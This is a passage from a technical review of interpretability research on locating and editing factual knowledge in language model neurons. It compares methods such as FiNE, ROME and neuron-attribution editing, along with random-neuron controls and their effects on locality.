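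The low success rates for edits to knowledge neurons were due in large part to the crude rule of adding and subtracting word vectors. An anonymous review draft of *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) includes an extra test, absent from the published results table, that uses FiNE's training step to change the neurons found by attribution. Success rose to 66.6%, 84.6% and 61.9%. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that a neuron has nothing to do with a fact.

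With the same training step, editing FiNE's neurons left other facts about the subject unchanged more often than editing the attribution neurons did in all three models. The rates for the attribution neurons were 76.8%, 59.4% and 84.0%.

### Training with other facts of the same relation

Zhou and colleagues (AAAI 2025) use negative examples in the edit instead of the search. They first look for neurons by adding noise to the whole prompt and restoring one neuron at a time. In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, about 1% of neurons clearly helped restore the right answer.

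Facts with the same relation shared many of these neurons. For each relation, the most frequent neuron in GPT-2 Small appeared for 99.4% of the facts on average, and the second most frequent for 98.7%. Similar relations, such as "created by" and "developed by", also shared neurons. Adding noise to the whole prompt probably exaggerates the overlap. The noise hides the relation as well as the subject, so a neuron that restores only the relation also gets credit.

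Set exclusion would throw these shared neurons out. Zhou and colleagues keep them and train them on two goals at once:

$$L = L_{\text{edit}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{same relation}}$$

The first term is low when the model gives the new answer. The second is low when the edit leaves the model's predictions for other subjects with the same relation unchanged, and α sets the balance between the two. To change the model's answer for the capital of France to Rome, the researcher would train on "Rome" for France while penalising any change in the predictions for Germany, Japan and Egypt.

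The model doesn't need to answer these additional prompts correctly, because the second term only serves to keep its predictions unchanged, right or wrong. This removes a practical difficulty with negative examples in the search, where facts the model can't recall are of no use.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 edits in GPT-2 XL and left out one ingredient at a time:

| Version | New answer | New answer on paraphrases | Other subjects unchanged |
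|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.5% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| Random training texts instead of the same relation | 98.5% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| Random neurons | 94.5% | 66.0% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8% | 70.0% | 30.7% |

Replacing random texts with facts of the same relation reduced the share of damaged facts from 43% to 21%, with almost no loss on paraphrases. This is better evidence for negative examples than Dai and colleagues' experiment, because nothing else differed between the two versions. The edits also succeeded equally often, so the improvement doesn't come from weaker edits, whereas QRNCA's partly did.

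The result, however, supports negative examples only as training data and has no bearing on whether they help select neurons. The training prompts also resemble the test prompts, since both ask about other subjects with the same relation. Zhou and colleagues do not test whether the edits damage other facts about the same subject, as edits by ROME and MEMIT do. The edits also involve about 3,000 neurons, or 1% of GPT-2 XL's feed-forward neurons, compared with four in Dai and colleagues' edits and 20 in FiNE's. Even with these precautions, about one in five of the other facts changed, slightly more than with ROME.

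### Does a good edit show where the fact was?

A successful edit doesn't prove that the search found the fact. Pan and colleagues cite a 2023 objection from Hase and colleagues that causal tracing gives little information about which layer to edit. Niu and colleagues also cite Hase and colleagues' finding that the results of causal tracing don't match the effects of ROME's edits.

Pan and colleagues' control experiments support the objection. When they ran ROME without its localization step, its success rate fell only from 98.7–99.4% to 96.1–96.8%, and other facts about the subject survived more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. They also restricted FiNE to a single layer of Llama 2, testing layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Edits succeeded at least 99% of the time in each layer, so if success showed where a fact is stored, the fact would have to be stored in all five.

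They then replaced FiNE's neurons with random ones and kept the training step the same. Success was 85.6% in GPT-J, 98.9% in Llama 2 and 100% in Llama 3. The next table shows locality, measured on other facts about the same subject, and how often the new answer appeared when the prompt used another name for the subject:

| Model | Locality, ROME | Locality, random neurons | Locality, FiNE | Other names, random neurons | Other names, FiNE |
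|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 85.0% | 84.2% | 60.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama 2 | 49.1% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 73.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3 | 41.9% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 79.0% | 89.6% |

FiNE keeps most of its locality advantage over ROME even when it edits randomly chosen neurons. In Llama 3, editing random neurons scores 42 points higher than ROME, and choosing the neurons carefully adds another six. In GPT-J, careful selection adds nothing. The improvement must come mainly from other differences between the methods, perhaps from changing so few parameters.

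In the review draft, edits to random neurons also succeeded more often than edits to the attribution neurons in all three models, using the same training step, and left at least as many other facts unchanged. The comparison may be unfair, because the random sets were presumably as large as FiNE's, and attribution searches usually return fewer neurons. Even so, these edits give little support to the claim that attribution had found where the model stores the fact.

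An edit can succeed even when the edited neuron had nothing to do with the original fact. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "The capital of France is ___" and has no effect on the probability of "Paris". A researcher changes its output weights so that it adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" per unit of activation. The logit of "Rome" rises by 10, and the model will probably answer "Rome". The edit works because the neuron is active on this prompt, and training can make use of any such neuron.

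High locality isn't proof either, because an edit to the same neuron has no effect on prompts about Germany if the neuron is inactive on them. Locality depends mainly on when a neuron is active, whereas an attribution score measures what the neuron contributes to the old answer. To keep an edit confined, a researcher needs neurons that are active on every paraphrase about the capital of France and inactive on prompts about other capitals or other facts about France. Negative examples could help find these neurons, but comparing activations might make more sense than comparing attribution scores.

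Defenders of localization can argue that the choice of neurons matters because edits to chosen and random neurons have different effects even when both succeed. In Llama 3, editing either FiNE's neurons or random neurons produced the new answer every time, but the edits to FiNE's neurons carried over to other names for the subject 10.6 points more often. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen neurons are sensitive to the fact. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, editing random neurons taught the model the new answer more slowly and damaged far more facts about other subjects.

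These results are weaker evidence than they look, though. A neuron that promotes "India" in many contexts is active whichever name is used for an Indian actor, so an edit to it would carry over to her other names whether or not the neuron encodes her citizenship. Zhou and colleagues' neurons may do well because they respond to the relation, which would make it easier to train them on one new answer while keeping the others. Both results suggest that a search can find useful places to edit, but they don't show that those places hold only one fact.

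A fact may also be stored in several places, as Hochman and colleagues' experiments with layers suggest. We would then expect edits to succeed in many layers, and their success would not be evidence against storage in any particular layer. But this possibility also weakens the original argument, because a successful edit in one place would no longer show that the model normally retrieves the fact there. Suppression is more informative on this point because it removes what a neuron already does without adding anything new.
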